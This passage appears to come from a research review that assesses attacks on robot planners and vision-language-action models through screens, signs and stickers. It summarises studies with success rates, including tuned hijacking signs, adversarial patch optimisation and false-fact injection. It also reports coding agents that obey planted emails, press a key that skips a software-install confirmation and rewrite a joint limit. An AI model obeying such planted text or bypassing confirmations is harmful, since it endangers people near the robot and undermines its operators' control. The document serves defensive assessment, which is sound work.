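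The wet-floor notice can still fit the simple rule if the operator has already told the robot to go slowly on wet floors. The notice then only supplies a fact, and the authority remains with the operator. The flagger's sign is harder because it is a real order from a third party entitled to give it, and an impostor's sign would show the same word. Dismissing every claim of authority in a scene would stop many of the notes that fooled GPT-4o, but it would also make the car drive past the flagger. Samarakoon and colleagues add that defences which hide or ignore scene text could interfere with reading warehouse shelves or medicine labels. The robot needs some rule about who may change which part of its behaviour, and it cannot get that rule from the words alone.

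### Models with no instruction-following layer

Developers can train a language model to put the user's instructions ahead of any that appear in fetched text. That training assumes the model treats both as instructions, which may not be true of a VLA. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives a useful way to think about this:

π(a | o, l) ∝ p(a | o) · p(l | a, o)

The probability that the policy chooses action a, given the image o and the instruction l, is proportional to the product of two terms. The first, p(a | o), is how likely the action is from the image alone, and the second, p(l | a, o), is how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. In many VLAs the image term appears to dominate, as the tests with changed instructions suggested.

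A sentence on a screen could change the image term just as a coloured box or a familiar table would, without the model treating it as an instruction that competes with l. If so, a standing instruction to ignore text in the scene would probably have no effect, because the model has not learned any behaviour that the warning could trigger. It might work better to add screens with irrelevant text to the training scenes, so that such text no longer predicts any particular movement.

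VLAs still respond to language. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions led a policy to switch to other behaviours it had learned, though often not the one requested. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which hostile text, given once at the start of a task, kept affecting the robot as new images came in. That text came through the instruction channel, which someone who controls only a screen cannot reach. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that VLAs trained on the same data but built on different VLMs differ substantially in how far visual cues can replace the instruction. Whether an attack on a VLA works like prompt injection therefore has to be tested on the particular model.

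### False commands and false facts

An operator might tell a robot to take a parcel to reception. A lobby screen could then order the robot to take it to the side door, or falsely announce that reception has moved there. Either message might divert the parcel, but only the order conflicts with the operator's instruction. A robot that accepted the announcement would go to the side door to carry out that instruction.

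*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares injected commands with injected false facts, using the same tasks, attacker goals and points of entry for both. The planners were language models that received a text description of the surroundings, including objects, positions, possible actions and the result of the last step. In one condition, the researchers inserted a command into that description. In the other, which they call environment state-text injection, they changed existing entries so that the attacker's goal appeared to follow from the facts. The operator's instruction stayed the same. The table shows how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal in each of three simulated test environments, with the rate for commands first and for false facts second. It includes only tasks that the robot completed when nobody interfered.

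| Planner | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.2% / 100% | 86.8% / 97.4% | 88.5% / 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 50.9% / 98.2% | 81.0% / 91.4% | 6.7% / 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 28.9% / 91.1% | 67.7% / 100% | 5.8% / 100% |

False facts did better than commands in all nine comparisons. The difference was most striking with Qwen-3.6-Plus in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, where almost every command failed at the planning stage and every set of false facts succeeded. Fewer attacks succeeded when the plans were executed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, false facts succeeded in 99.1% of plans on average and in 45.8% of completed runs, compared with 80.5% and 34.6% for commands.

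An attack that fails to achieve the attacker's goal can still change what the robot does. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in ProgPrompt, injected commands achieved that goal less often than false facts did, but changed the robot's sequence of actions more. Unplanned movements by a physical machine are themselves a risk, and an attack success rate does not count them.

These results do not carry over directly to a screen. The researchers typed the false entries straight into the planner's input, so no camera or recognition software had to produce them. In their one demonstration on a humanoid robot, the robot left its set route and walked towards a computer, but a person had again written the description of the room. When the researchers stopped matching each false fact to the kind of entry that normally holds such information, the attack's success rate in planning fell from 100% to 12.5%. The 100% figure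 appears to come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in AI2-THOR, where commands reached 88.5%, so a badly placed false fact may do much worse than an order. A screen's announcement would be as effective as a well-placed false fact only if the robot's own software turned it into an ordinary entry about the room, as happened with the stickers that Iranmanesh and Liu used. Some of the "facts" were also rules about what stage the task had reached, which are close to instructions.

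The results from Liu, Wang and colleagues add weight to the concern that a filter built to catch commands would miss forged facts, although they did not test one. David C warns that such filters are unreliable even against commands, because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. A false report that a door is locked need not contain a command, and it may be worded identically to a true one. The robot can detect the false report only by checking the door or consulting a source that the attacker doesn't control.

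GPT-4o kept following two notes despite the warning. One was of this type, falsely stating that the correct basket was out of service. The warning was to ignore instructions, and a status report is arguably not an instruction. But the other note was a plain prohibition, which the warning clearly covered, so the wording of the warning cannot be the whole explanation.

### Whether this is ordinary sensor spoofing

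A security engineer could object that attacks through screens need no new name because they are a form of sensor spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a misleading signal so that the machine acts on it. Engineers have studied sensor spoofing for years. On this view, the familiar remedies, such as comparing several sensors and limiting speed and force, would apply whether the screen showed words, a pattern or a picture of a corridor.

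This view seems right for much of what a screen can do. It covers false pictures and adversarial patches, suits VLAs that treat text as one more visual cue, and handles false facts better than the comparison with chatbots does. It also draws attention to the physical limits that matter most if everything else fails. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) fits this view, since it proposes to protect VLAs by checking vision against proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joints and position.

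The view fails when the robot correctly reads a written order. If the lobby screen tells robots to leave the building, a second camera will confirm that the screen shows those words, and the robot's joint sensor readings will not conflict with them. Every measurement is accurate, but the robot still has to decide whether it should accept orders from the screen. Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly say that earlier research on perception attacks mostly dealt with errors of observation or control, not with what a language planner accepts as evidence. An assessor who used only spoofing tests could therefore pass a robot that detects every false image but obeys any sign it can read.

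## Describing the attacker: what a screen permits that a printed sign does not

Whether a robot obeys a screen or only misreads it, the risk depends on who can change the picture. An assessor should record who controls each screen in the robot's view, what that person knows about the robot, what they want it to do, and whether they can watch the robot and change the picture in response. This last ability matters mainly for screens, because a printed sign stays the same until somebody replaces it.

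### Who controls the screen

A screen's owner has the most freedom. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a UC Santa Cruz study of command hijacking, describes an attacker who owns a rooftop and can put any message where a landing drone will see it. It also describes an attacker who brings a removable display, shows the message and deletes it afterwards. Neither attacker touches the vehicle or tampers with its camera feed.

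An intruder in a signage network can control a screen without going near it. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) proposed this route for internet-connected roadside billboards in *Phantom of the ADAS* (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). The route is realistic, since hackers had already made digital signs play pornography (TechSpot: *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision*).

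An advertiser usually controls one slot in a screen's schedule. *SnapGuard* (2026), which is about detecting prompt injection against software agents in screenshots of web pages, similarly separates an attacker who supplies one image, such as a seller uploading a product photo, from one who owns the whole site. The advertiser may also be innocent. *bAdvertisement* (2022) considers an attacker who hides a road sign in someone else's advertisement at the printing house, and anyone who handles the video file for a digital screen could presumably do the same.

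A passer-by can hold up a phone or tablet in the robot's view. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, call humanoid robots "perimeter-less assets" because people can walk up to them in hospitals, factories and public places. At the time, they knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. With so little history, an assessor has to judge how likely an attack is from who can reach the robot's field of view.

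Some harmful content has no attacker behind it. *bAdvertisement* shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. A screen that plays advertisements all day gives a robot many more chances to make such mistakes than a fixed sign does.

| Who controls the content | What they can change | Can they watch and respond? | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
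| Screen's owner or operator | Everything, for as long as they like | Yes, from nearby or through a camera | Who has the password to the screen? |
| Intruder in the signage network | Everything, on every screen they reach | Only with a view of the robot | Can someone reach the screen's software from the internet? |
| Advertiser | One slot, usually supplied in advance | Usually not | Does anyone review the whole video, including very short scenes? |
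| Passer-by with a phone | A small screen at close range | Yes | How close can strangers get to the camera? |
| Nobody with intent | Ordinary notices, films and advertisements | No | What do the screens normally show? |

### What the attacker knows and wants

Studies differ greatly in how much they assume the attacker knows. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can query its model, but doesn't know the model's weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of adversarial patches against VLAs, considers both an attacker with full access to the model and one who can only submit images and instructions and observe the predicted actions. Nassi and colleagues needed no access to the model, because they used a picture of an ordinary stop sign.

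Readable text and familiar pictures need less preparation than computed patterns, but an assessor should not assume that attackers rarely have full access to a robot's model. Anyone can download an open model such as OpenVLA and prepare an adversarial patch against it in private.

An attacker with less access can learn by trial and error. Burbano and colleagues describe a one-word sign that failed against a driving system in one set of colours and succeeded in another. Changing a printed sign's colours means printing a new sign, but someone with a screen could try several versions in a minute and watch whether the robot slows down or turns. How well this works would depend on how clearly the robot's behaviour shows that a version has had an effect.

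The attacker's aim need not be destructive. In one screen study, the attacker wants another vehicle to stop so that the attacker's own car can cross a junction first. In another, a lorry driver might want to get past a speed camera. The aims Burbano and colleagues list are slowing a mission, causing unsafe manoeuvres and making the vehicle abandon its task. *SnapGuard* adds password theft, which matters for any robot with access to its user's accounts.

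Disrupting a robot is probably easier than directing it. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an 18 cm square printed patch in front of a real robot arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. Those figures count failed tasks, so they are evidence of disruption. Making the arm hand over a particular object would require much more specific control. An assessor should list "stop the robot" and "send the robot to the side door" separately and estimate the likelihood of each.

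### Pictures that last half a second

Nassi and colleagues use the term "phantom" for a depthless picture that a car treats as a real object. They tested phantoms on two commercial systems, the Tesla Model X and a driver-assistance device called the Mobileye 630. They projected some of the phantoms and showed others on a screen that stood in for a digital billboard.

For the billboard test in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube, for a total of 500 milliseconds. They played the video on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and drove a Tesla towards it with Autopilot engaged. The car detected the sign in the corner of the screen and stopped in the road. The Mobileye device also issued false notifications in response to phantom signs.

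Neither the Tesla's radar nor its ultrasonic sensors could have detected a solid stop sign in the corner of the picture, but the car acted on the camera anyway. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for an object even if only one sensor detects it. That would make sense when the radar misses a pedestrian, but it also means that extra sensors do not protect a robot unless its software lets their readings override the camera's.

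This was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate for billboards. The cars' hardware also dates from 2020 or earlier. The attack is closer to sensor spoofing than to prompt injection, because the researchers attribute the failure to an object detector that could not tell a picture of a sign from a real sign.

Brief images may also work less well on a robot with a slow planner. TechSpot reported that 0.42 seconds was long enough to fool the Tesla and an eighth of a second the Mobileye, but both systems process video continuously. Suppose a VLM planner takes one image every T seconds and a message appears once for d seconds, where d is shorter than T. If the timing is random, the chance that the planner receives an image of the message is:

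p = d / T

If a model on the robot receives an image every two seconds, a message shown for half a second has a 25% chance of appearing in one. Showing the message four times at unrelated moments raises the chance that it appears at least once to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The planner would still have to read the message and act on it. Showing the message for longer or more often makes the robot more likely to capture it, but also makes people more likely to notice it. To estimate the chance of capture, an assessor needs to know how often each model on the robot receives an image.

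Later attacks have used other surfaces. *bAdvertisement* hid a speed-limit sign in a printed lottery advertisement on the back of a car, and a Mobileye 630 PRO in a following car read it as a real sign. The printed sign could not be made to appear for only half a second, however. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test in which a projector casts false lane lines onto a track. The projector switches on five seconds into the run and stays on throughout an eight-second attack window.

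### Pictures that change with the robot's position

Let d_t be the picture on a surface at step t and x_t the robot's position. A printed sign shows the same picture at every step, but a display can use a rule, h, to choose its picture from where the robot is:

d_t = h(x_t)

Print can imitate this to a limited extent. *PHANTOM* (2025) used an anamorphic image, which looks right only from a particular viewpoint, against simulated vehicles. The attack succeeded every time at 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy conditions. The designer has to choose the distance in advance, whereas someone operating a display can wait to see which way the robot turns.

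Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, put adversarial patches on flat screens attached to a parked car to stop the YOLOv2 object detector from recognising the car. They used 28-inch and 32-inch screens and filmed from four metres away. One screen on the back, showing a single patch, hid the car from the detector in at most 43% of video frames. Adding a second screen on the side raised that to 74%.

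Changing the patch as the camera moved helped in some views and hurt in others. From behind, the best result rose from 74% of frames with one patch to 81% with two, then fell with three or four. From the side, one patch worked in 90% of frames and two patches in at most 12%. The best result over a full quarter-circle was 80%. The researchers switched the patches by hand, so the test shows what a position-tracking screen could do but does not cover the tracking itself.

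In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Chahe, Wang and colleagues automated the choice of patch and mounted the screen away from the object they wanted misclassified. Two small robot cars approached a junction with a traffic sign. One carried a seven-inch screen on its side, showing a patch meant to make the other car's detector report the traffic sign as a stop sign. The attacker had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv5. The researchers sorted their training images into three groups by distance and computed a patch for each group. During the attack, the car with the screen used the other car's position to choose which patch to show.

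A patch that made a stop sign appear in empty space might fail, because the victim car could compare the camera's report with its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Chahe and colleagues therefore chose the patch, δ, to maximise this score:

O(δ) = E[p_target · p_obj · IoU(b_target, b_orig)]

Here p_target is the detector's confidence that it has found a stop sign, and p_obj is its confidence that there is any object there. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by two boxes divided by the total area they cover. The boxes are b_target, the detector's outline of the false stop sign, and b_orig, the outline of the real traffic sign. E is the average over the detections that overlap the real sign. When the score is high, the false stop sign appears where a solid sign stands, so the lidar would also detect an object there. Adding a depth sensor would therefore not stop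 this attack, though it might stop a phantom on a billboard.

The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported a stop sign with confidence above 0.5. Chahe and colleagues evaluated about 1,000 frames for each type of sign.

| Real sign | Changing patch on screen | Fixed patch on screen | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
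| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Making the patch respond to distance added between 3 and 10 percentage points, while moving from paper to a screen added much more. The comparison with paper may be unfair because the printed patches could use only colours that a printer can reproduce. The results from the real robot arm also show that a printed patch can be very effective. The percentages are also measured per frame, so a car that needs several consecutive detections before it brakes would be harder to stop than 39.9% suggests, and one that reacts to a single detection would be easier to stop.

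### From the screen to the camera

A patch looks different once a screen has displayed it and a camera has recorded it. Chahe and colleagues modelled this change with a small neural network called SIT-Net, short for Screen Image Transformation Network. They showed patch-like images on the screen, photographed them, and straightened and cropped each photograph to match its original. The network then learned to predict the photograph from the original by minimising an error with three parts:

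L = L_MSE + 0.02 L_P + 0.01 L_TV

L_MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. L_P compares the two images using features from another vision network, which better measures how similar they look. L_TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. When computing a patch, the researchers passed each version through SIT-Net before the detector, so they were optimising what the camera would record.

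They also computed patches without SIT-Net. These worked when the researchers pasted them into images, but their success rate fell to zero on the real screen. A high success rate for computed patches pasted into images therefore does not show that they would work on a screen. The failure on this one screen also does not rule out success by a better-prepared attacker. Readable text is probably less fragile than computed patches, since people design letters to survive changes of colour and contrast.

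### Many robots and little evidence

One message on a signage network can reach every robot that passes any of its screens, whereas a printed campaign would need someone to visit each site. Far fewer robots may respond to the message, because different models react differently to the same text. An attacker could cycle through versions written for different robots, but each version would then be visible for less time.

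The attacker can also remove the content instantly. According to Nassi and colleagues, a phantom leaves no evidence at the scene, and Burbano and colleagues include deletion in their threat model for that reason. Evidence may still survive in the screen's playback records or the robot's stored images. A robot that saves one image per second has an even chance of recording a half-second message, so an assessor should compare the storage rate with the shortest message that could affect the robot. Without an image of the message, investigators might attribute the robot's behaviour to a software fault.

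### Glare, angle, flicker and distance

Screens have weaknesses that printed signs don't. Hoory and colleagues noted that sunlight and reflections brighten the picture on a screen, and they tested in an underground car park where the light resembled a cloudy day. Patches that Chahe and colleagues trained indoors worked outdoors at various times of day, but the researchers saw room for improvement in very harsh light.

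Viewing angle limits both printed signs and screens. A flat sign or screen turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and many screens also lose contrast when viewed from the side. In one test by Hoory and colleagues, the attack almost always failed once the camera had moved far enough to see the sides of the car, and they needed more screens to cover those views.

Flicker happens because a screen and a camera refresh on separate schedules. With a short exposure, the camera may record dark bands, or parts of two successive pictures in one frame. The effect depends on the screen and camera, so the simplest check is to record the screen with the robot's own camera at its normal settings.

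For readable text, a short calculation gives a first estimate of the distance at which a screen matters:

letter height in pixels = focal length in pixels × letter height / distance

The focal length in pixels describes how strongly the camera magnifies. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of about 56 degrees has a focal length of about 600 pixels. Letters 5 cm high and 3 metres away then span 600 × 0.05 / 3 = 10 pixels.

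With the same camera, letters 20 cm high on a large lobby screen span 10 pixels at 12 metres, but letters 1.5 cm high on a phone have to be within 90 cm to span as many. A passer-by with a phone would therefore have to stand very close, unless the robot's camera has a longer focal length or higher resolution. The assessor must measure the letters in the image that the model receives. If the software shrinks the picture from 640 to 224 pixels wide, the focal length falls to 210 pixels, and letters 5 cm high at 3 metres span only 3.5 pixels.

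No single number of pixels is safe for every model, as the document tests by Chen and colleagues showed even with clean files. The formula also covers only text, but a false picture of a corridor could fool a robot that is too far away to read any text on the screen.

Poor image quality can make a robot more likely to attempt a dangerous task. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports an experiment by Robocurve, a company that studies robot safety. Five AI models controlled two robot arms and received dangerous instructions, such as to stab an object that was in fact a doll. They attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials with a normal image and in 263 of 300 with a blurred one. The researchers altered the camera feed directly and gave the instructions themselves, so the experiment did not test an attack through a screen. It does suggest that blur can hide the detail that would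 have made a model refuse, so an assessor should not count a poor view as a safeguard.

### Robots that read or operate a screen

Distance and glare offer little protection when a robot's job is to read a screen, because the robot moves close to the display and faces it. It then acts on what the screen shows. More people could also attack such a robot, because someone who cannot control the screen may still be able to send content to it.

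*MIRAGE* (2026) studied this kind of attacker with software agents that operate mobile phones. The attacker could change only ordinary user content, such as a product review, and could not alter the app, the phone or the agent. In one example, a user wanted to know what reviewers thought of a product's battery life, and a single planted review led the agent to add the product to the shopping cart. A robot that reads a phone screen through its camera could see the same review, although the study did not test robots.

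Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code, as controllers of a robot arm. The agents could see through a camera, read files and email, and write programs that moved the arm. In the notation used so far:

a_t = π(l, o_0:t, c_0:t)

The action is now a program. The agent uses every camera image up to that point, and c_0:t is all the text its software tools have returned.

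In one attack, an email asks the agent to press Enter while a dialog for installing malicious software is open on a computer. Agent software normally asks the user for confirmation before it installs anything. But when the agent's robot arm presses the physical key, the computer responds as if a person had consented, and the confirmation step never runs. In another attack, an email falsely states that one of the arm's joints can rotate by at most 40 degrees, and the agent changes the configured limit from 320 degrees to 40. The new limit then restricts the arm in every later task.

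Sun and Zhang tested three models, including GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, in simulation. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 81.8% to 90.9% of cases, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation. The benchmark is small, and those percentages correspond to 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the best and worst results differ by one case.

All of these injections entered through c, as emails, software updates from a supposed vendor or output from the robot's driver software, and none entered through o, as text on a screen that the camera recorded. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real arm, without injections. The study is strong evidence that these agents obey planted text and that a robot arm can turn that text into a key press, but it does not measure how often an agent would obey the same email if it were read from a monitor.

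If a robot can use a computer's keyboard or touchscreen, an assessor should treat everyone who can make text appear on the screen as a possible attacker, including anyone who can send an email or post a review. The assessor should also record what the robot could confirm, buy, install or disclose by pressing a key, because the computer may be unable to tell whether the robot or the owner pressed it.

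## What tests with written instructions have found

Researchers have tested robot planners with printed notes, signs, stickers, text pasted into images and, in one case, text on a real screen. Attack success rates range from 0% for some messages to 100% for others. Much of this variation comes from how the tests were designed, so an assessor needs to know the medium, the model and the definition of success for each rate.

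### Fixed notes against an operator's command

Samarakoon and colleagues give the clearest comparison between kinds of message, because they changed the notes while keeping the rest of the test the same. They wrote 20 notes and photographed each one on three arrangements of their sorting table. Each model then received every photograph with three versions of the operator's command, ten times per combination. Including a harmless greeting used as a control, there were 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded only if the item and basket in the model's answer matched what the note was meant to produce, so a confused answer would not normally count.

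Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the notes in 29.4% of trials and GPT-4o in 27.0%, but Qwen3-VL-32B in only 5.0%. The greeting scored 0% on all three models, so the wording of the notes caused the effect, not just the presence of paper. The researchers tested each of the 567 combinations of model, photograph and command ten times, with the models set to give their most predictable answers. The repeats should therefore mostly agree, so the trial count overstates the evidence a little.

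Notes that imitated workplace labels never worked, and notes that falsely claimed authority worked best on GPT-4o and Gemini. Notes that contradicted the command worked 20% to 40% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% to 47% on Gemini, depending on how the operator phrased the task.

Five more notes replaced the sorting rule, for instance by assigning fruit to a different basket. They failed every time when the operator only named a basket. When the operator spelled out the whole rule, they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini, 20% on GPT-4o and 6% on Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. A more detailed command therefore doesn't reliably protect against injection. Across all 20 notes, the success rate on Gemini was 21.3% with the simplest command and 41.2% with the full rule.

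These averages hide large differences between individual notes. A false order from an operator succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. Even if GPT-4o and Gemini followed that note every time, Qwen must have followed it in roughly 40% of its trials or more, although its overall figure is 5.0%. Another note, which asked for a different object, always worked on Gemini when the operator had named a basket and never worked on the other two models. Because someone who controls a screen can try several notes, the rate for the most successful note matters more in a risk assessment than the average of all 20.

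### Why one model resisted most of the notes

Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low figure mainly to inattention. In most of the failed attacks, Qwen's explanation did not mention the note. A model that mostly ignores text in the scene will pass this test without any rule about whose instructions to follow, but larger or brighter text could still redirect it.

The published figures support only part of this reading. Samarakoon and colleagues write that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned the note, yet they also report that it explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks. It is possible to work back from their percentages to approximate shares of all the attack trials:

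| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation did not mention the note | 65% | 50% | 76% |
| Mentioned the note and rejected it | 8% | 21% | 19% |
| Followed the note | 27% | 29% | 5% |

Qwen left the note out of its explanation more often than the other two models, which fits inattention. But when it mentioned the note, Qwen followed it in only about a fifth of cases, compared with more than half for Gemini and about three quarters for GPT-4o. Inattention probably explains much of Qwen's resistance, and some explicit rejection seems to have helped. The evidence for both explanations is indirect, because a model can read a note without mentioning it.

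An assessor can first ask the planner to read out the text in its camera image. If the planner cannot, a low attack success rate on that image shows only that the text was hard to read.

### Signs tuned for wording and appearance

Samarakoon and colleagues used fixed notes, while Burbano and colleagues, in *CHAI*, searched for signs that worked, choosing the wording and appearance together. They tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. The second used DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about six camera images before it chooses an action. The third used CloudTrack, which searches a drone's camera images for a vehicle that matches a description, here a particular town's police car.

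The search had two stages. First, a language model proposed short phrases and received a score for each one, which guided its next proposals. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colours, kept those that worked on the most images and looked for better ones nearby. In the notation used for planners, the attacker looks for the sign s* that solves:

s* = argmax_s Σ_i 1(π_high(l, o_i ⊕ s) = z_i*)

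Here o_i ⊕ s is camera image i with sign s added, and z_i* is the output the attacker wants for that image. The function 1 equals one if the planner gives that output and zero otherwise. The sum counts the images on which the sign works, and dividing it by the number of images gives the attack success rate. The attacker wants a single sign that works across many views because the attacker can't know which image the robot will take.

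On the images used for the search, the signs succeeded against GPT-4o in 72.8% of landing decisions, 81.8% of driving decisions and 92.0% of tracking decisions. The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, but the highest tracking figure in its results is 92.5%, for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues then pasted the same signs into new images. The next table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on those images without and with a sign.

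| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, tuned sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, tuned sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The columns with a sign need to be compared with those without one. InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving trials with no sign in view, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the sign accounted for almost all of the attacker's success rate.

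InternVL's figures also vary a good deal by chance. When Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to the images, its landing rate rose from 52.2% to 62.5% and its tracking rate from 66.5% to 76.5%. Rain is unlikely to make a sign easier to read, so differences of ten points between InternVL's results may be due to chance. The collection contains only a little over 100 images.

Burbano and colleagues also separated the effects of wording and appearance. With well-chosen phrases in plain colours, the tracking attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 86.5% of cases, and tuned colours raised this to 92.0%. With tuned colours but poorly chosen words, it never succeeded. Appearance mattered far more in the landing task, where tuning it raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. An assessor who tests only black text on white could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

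A sign tuned for one view of the roofs did better on that view, at 84.4%, but fell to 48.4% on new images. A printed sign has to work from wherever the robot is. A display that tracks the robot's position could show a different version for each view and might come closer to 84.4%, although nobody in this study tried it.

Two of the three tasks relied on false information more than on orders. In the tracking task, the text labelled an ordinary car as a police car. In a simulated flight, the sign on the dangerous roof gave a false assurance of safety. CHAI's highest rates are therefore evidence that planners treat the text they read as true, and only the driving task comes close to testing whether they follow a command. This affects the choice of defence because a rule against taking orders from signs would not clearly cover a false label.

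These rates may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Burbano and colleagues limited the search to ten phrases and a few visual properties to reduce the number of model queries, and they expect a larger search would do better. But someone holding up a phone in a lobby may lack both the knowledge of the planner and the access to its model that the researchers assumed.

### From a planner's answer to a robot's action

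Burbano and colleagues tested signs outside a computer by printing them and putting them in front of a small robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The attacker wanted a command to proceed, which would cause a collision. The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the second vehicle and the sign, and photographed each scene with the robot's camera.

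GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign. The rate rose to 87.8% with the sign on the second vehicle and to 92.5% with the sign beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1% in the same two conditions. The paper's headline claim of at least 87% on a real vehicle therefore holds for GPT-4o but not for InternVL. The rates count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions.

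In its written explanation for one of these cases, GPT-4o identified the other vehicle and noted that moving forward could lead to a collision, but recommended moving forward because the sign indicated that this was safe. The planner had perceived the obstacle correctly, so a better camera would not have helped. A separate collision check that does not read text could have stopped the vehicle.

A simulated flight came closer to measuring actions. The drone flew towards two adjacent roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign, it landed there in 92% of runs. The planner saw the sign from changing heights and angles, and the drone carried out the planner's decision. The researchers replayed only one flight path, so the result is weak evidence about other approach paths or other pairs of roofs.

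Iranmanesh and Liu tested the effect of misleading stickers on whole tasks in simulated homes. They started with 1,199 episodes, each with a different combination of home, object and starting position. The robot completed only a small fraction of these even without stickers, so they evaluated the attack on 59 episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker rather than to the robot's ordinary limitations. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 (67.8%).

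That selection is reasonable for isolating the effect of a sticker, but the resulting rate estimates how often a sticker causes a failure in tasks where the cause is clear, not how often a household robot of this kind would fail overall. The result also depends on the CLIP component that Iranmanesh and Liu added to the robot. It is still useful evidence that a misread word can lead to a wrong grasp and delivery, at least in simulation, even when no one tunes the text's appearance or controls the robot's view of it.

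### Text on a real screen

One study, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested text on a real screen, as well as on a paper bag, a book and a wall poster. A wheeled vehicle sent its camera images to a server, where a VLM chose navigation commands such as turning left or moving forward. The attacker did not know what the user had asked the robot to do and could not test messages on the robot itself. The researchers therefore chose messages in advance by measuring how reliably another model could read them in varied scenes.

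An attack counted as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's answer, which is an easier standard to meet than those of the other studies. The attack would count as successful even if the model quoted the sign and then refused to follow it, although the short list of permitted navigation commands makes such answers less likely. The measure also does not record where the vehicle went.

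| Model | Bag | Book | Poster | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 92% | 82% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 60% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro (early version) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini Flash (early version) | 98% | 98% | 62% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 5% |

For five of the six models, the screen worked as well as the best paper surface. This is the most direct evidence that a VLM planner can take instructions from a display. It also counters the objection that glare or flicker would generally make on-screen text unreadable to these models. Llama's 5% shows that changing the surface can matter a great deal for one model, but Ling and colleagues do not explain this result. They also do not report the screen's size or brightness, or the number of trials for each surface, so readers cannot tell from the paper how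 an ordinary lobby screen would compare.

The same five models also scored 98% with the paper bag. With rates so close to the maximum, the test cannot show whether a screen is slightly better or worse than paper. Finding a difference would require a harder test, with smaller text or a greater distance.

Ling and colleagues varied distance, angle and blur, apparently without the screen. At one metre, the attack success rate was between 81% and 99%, depending on the model. It fell to between 50% and 89% at three metres and to between 5% and 36% at five metres. Turning the text 20 degrees away from the camera made almost no difference, but at 60 degrees no model's rate exceeded 31%. On rough ground, where the moving camera blurred the image, rates fell to between 25% and 55%. Poor lighting weakened the attack much less, and it still worked in 55% to 97% of cases at night. Text on a lit screen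 should depend even less on the light in the room.

These limits are less reassuring for a moving robot than for a fixed camera. Ling and colleagues point out that text placed along the robot's route looks larger to its camera as the robot approaches. An instruction on a screen that has no effect on the planner at five metres may be one it follows at two.

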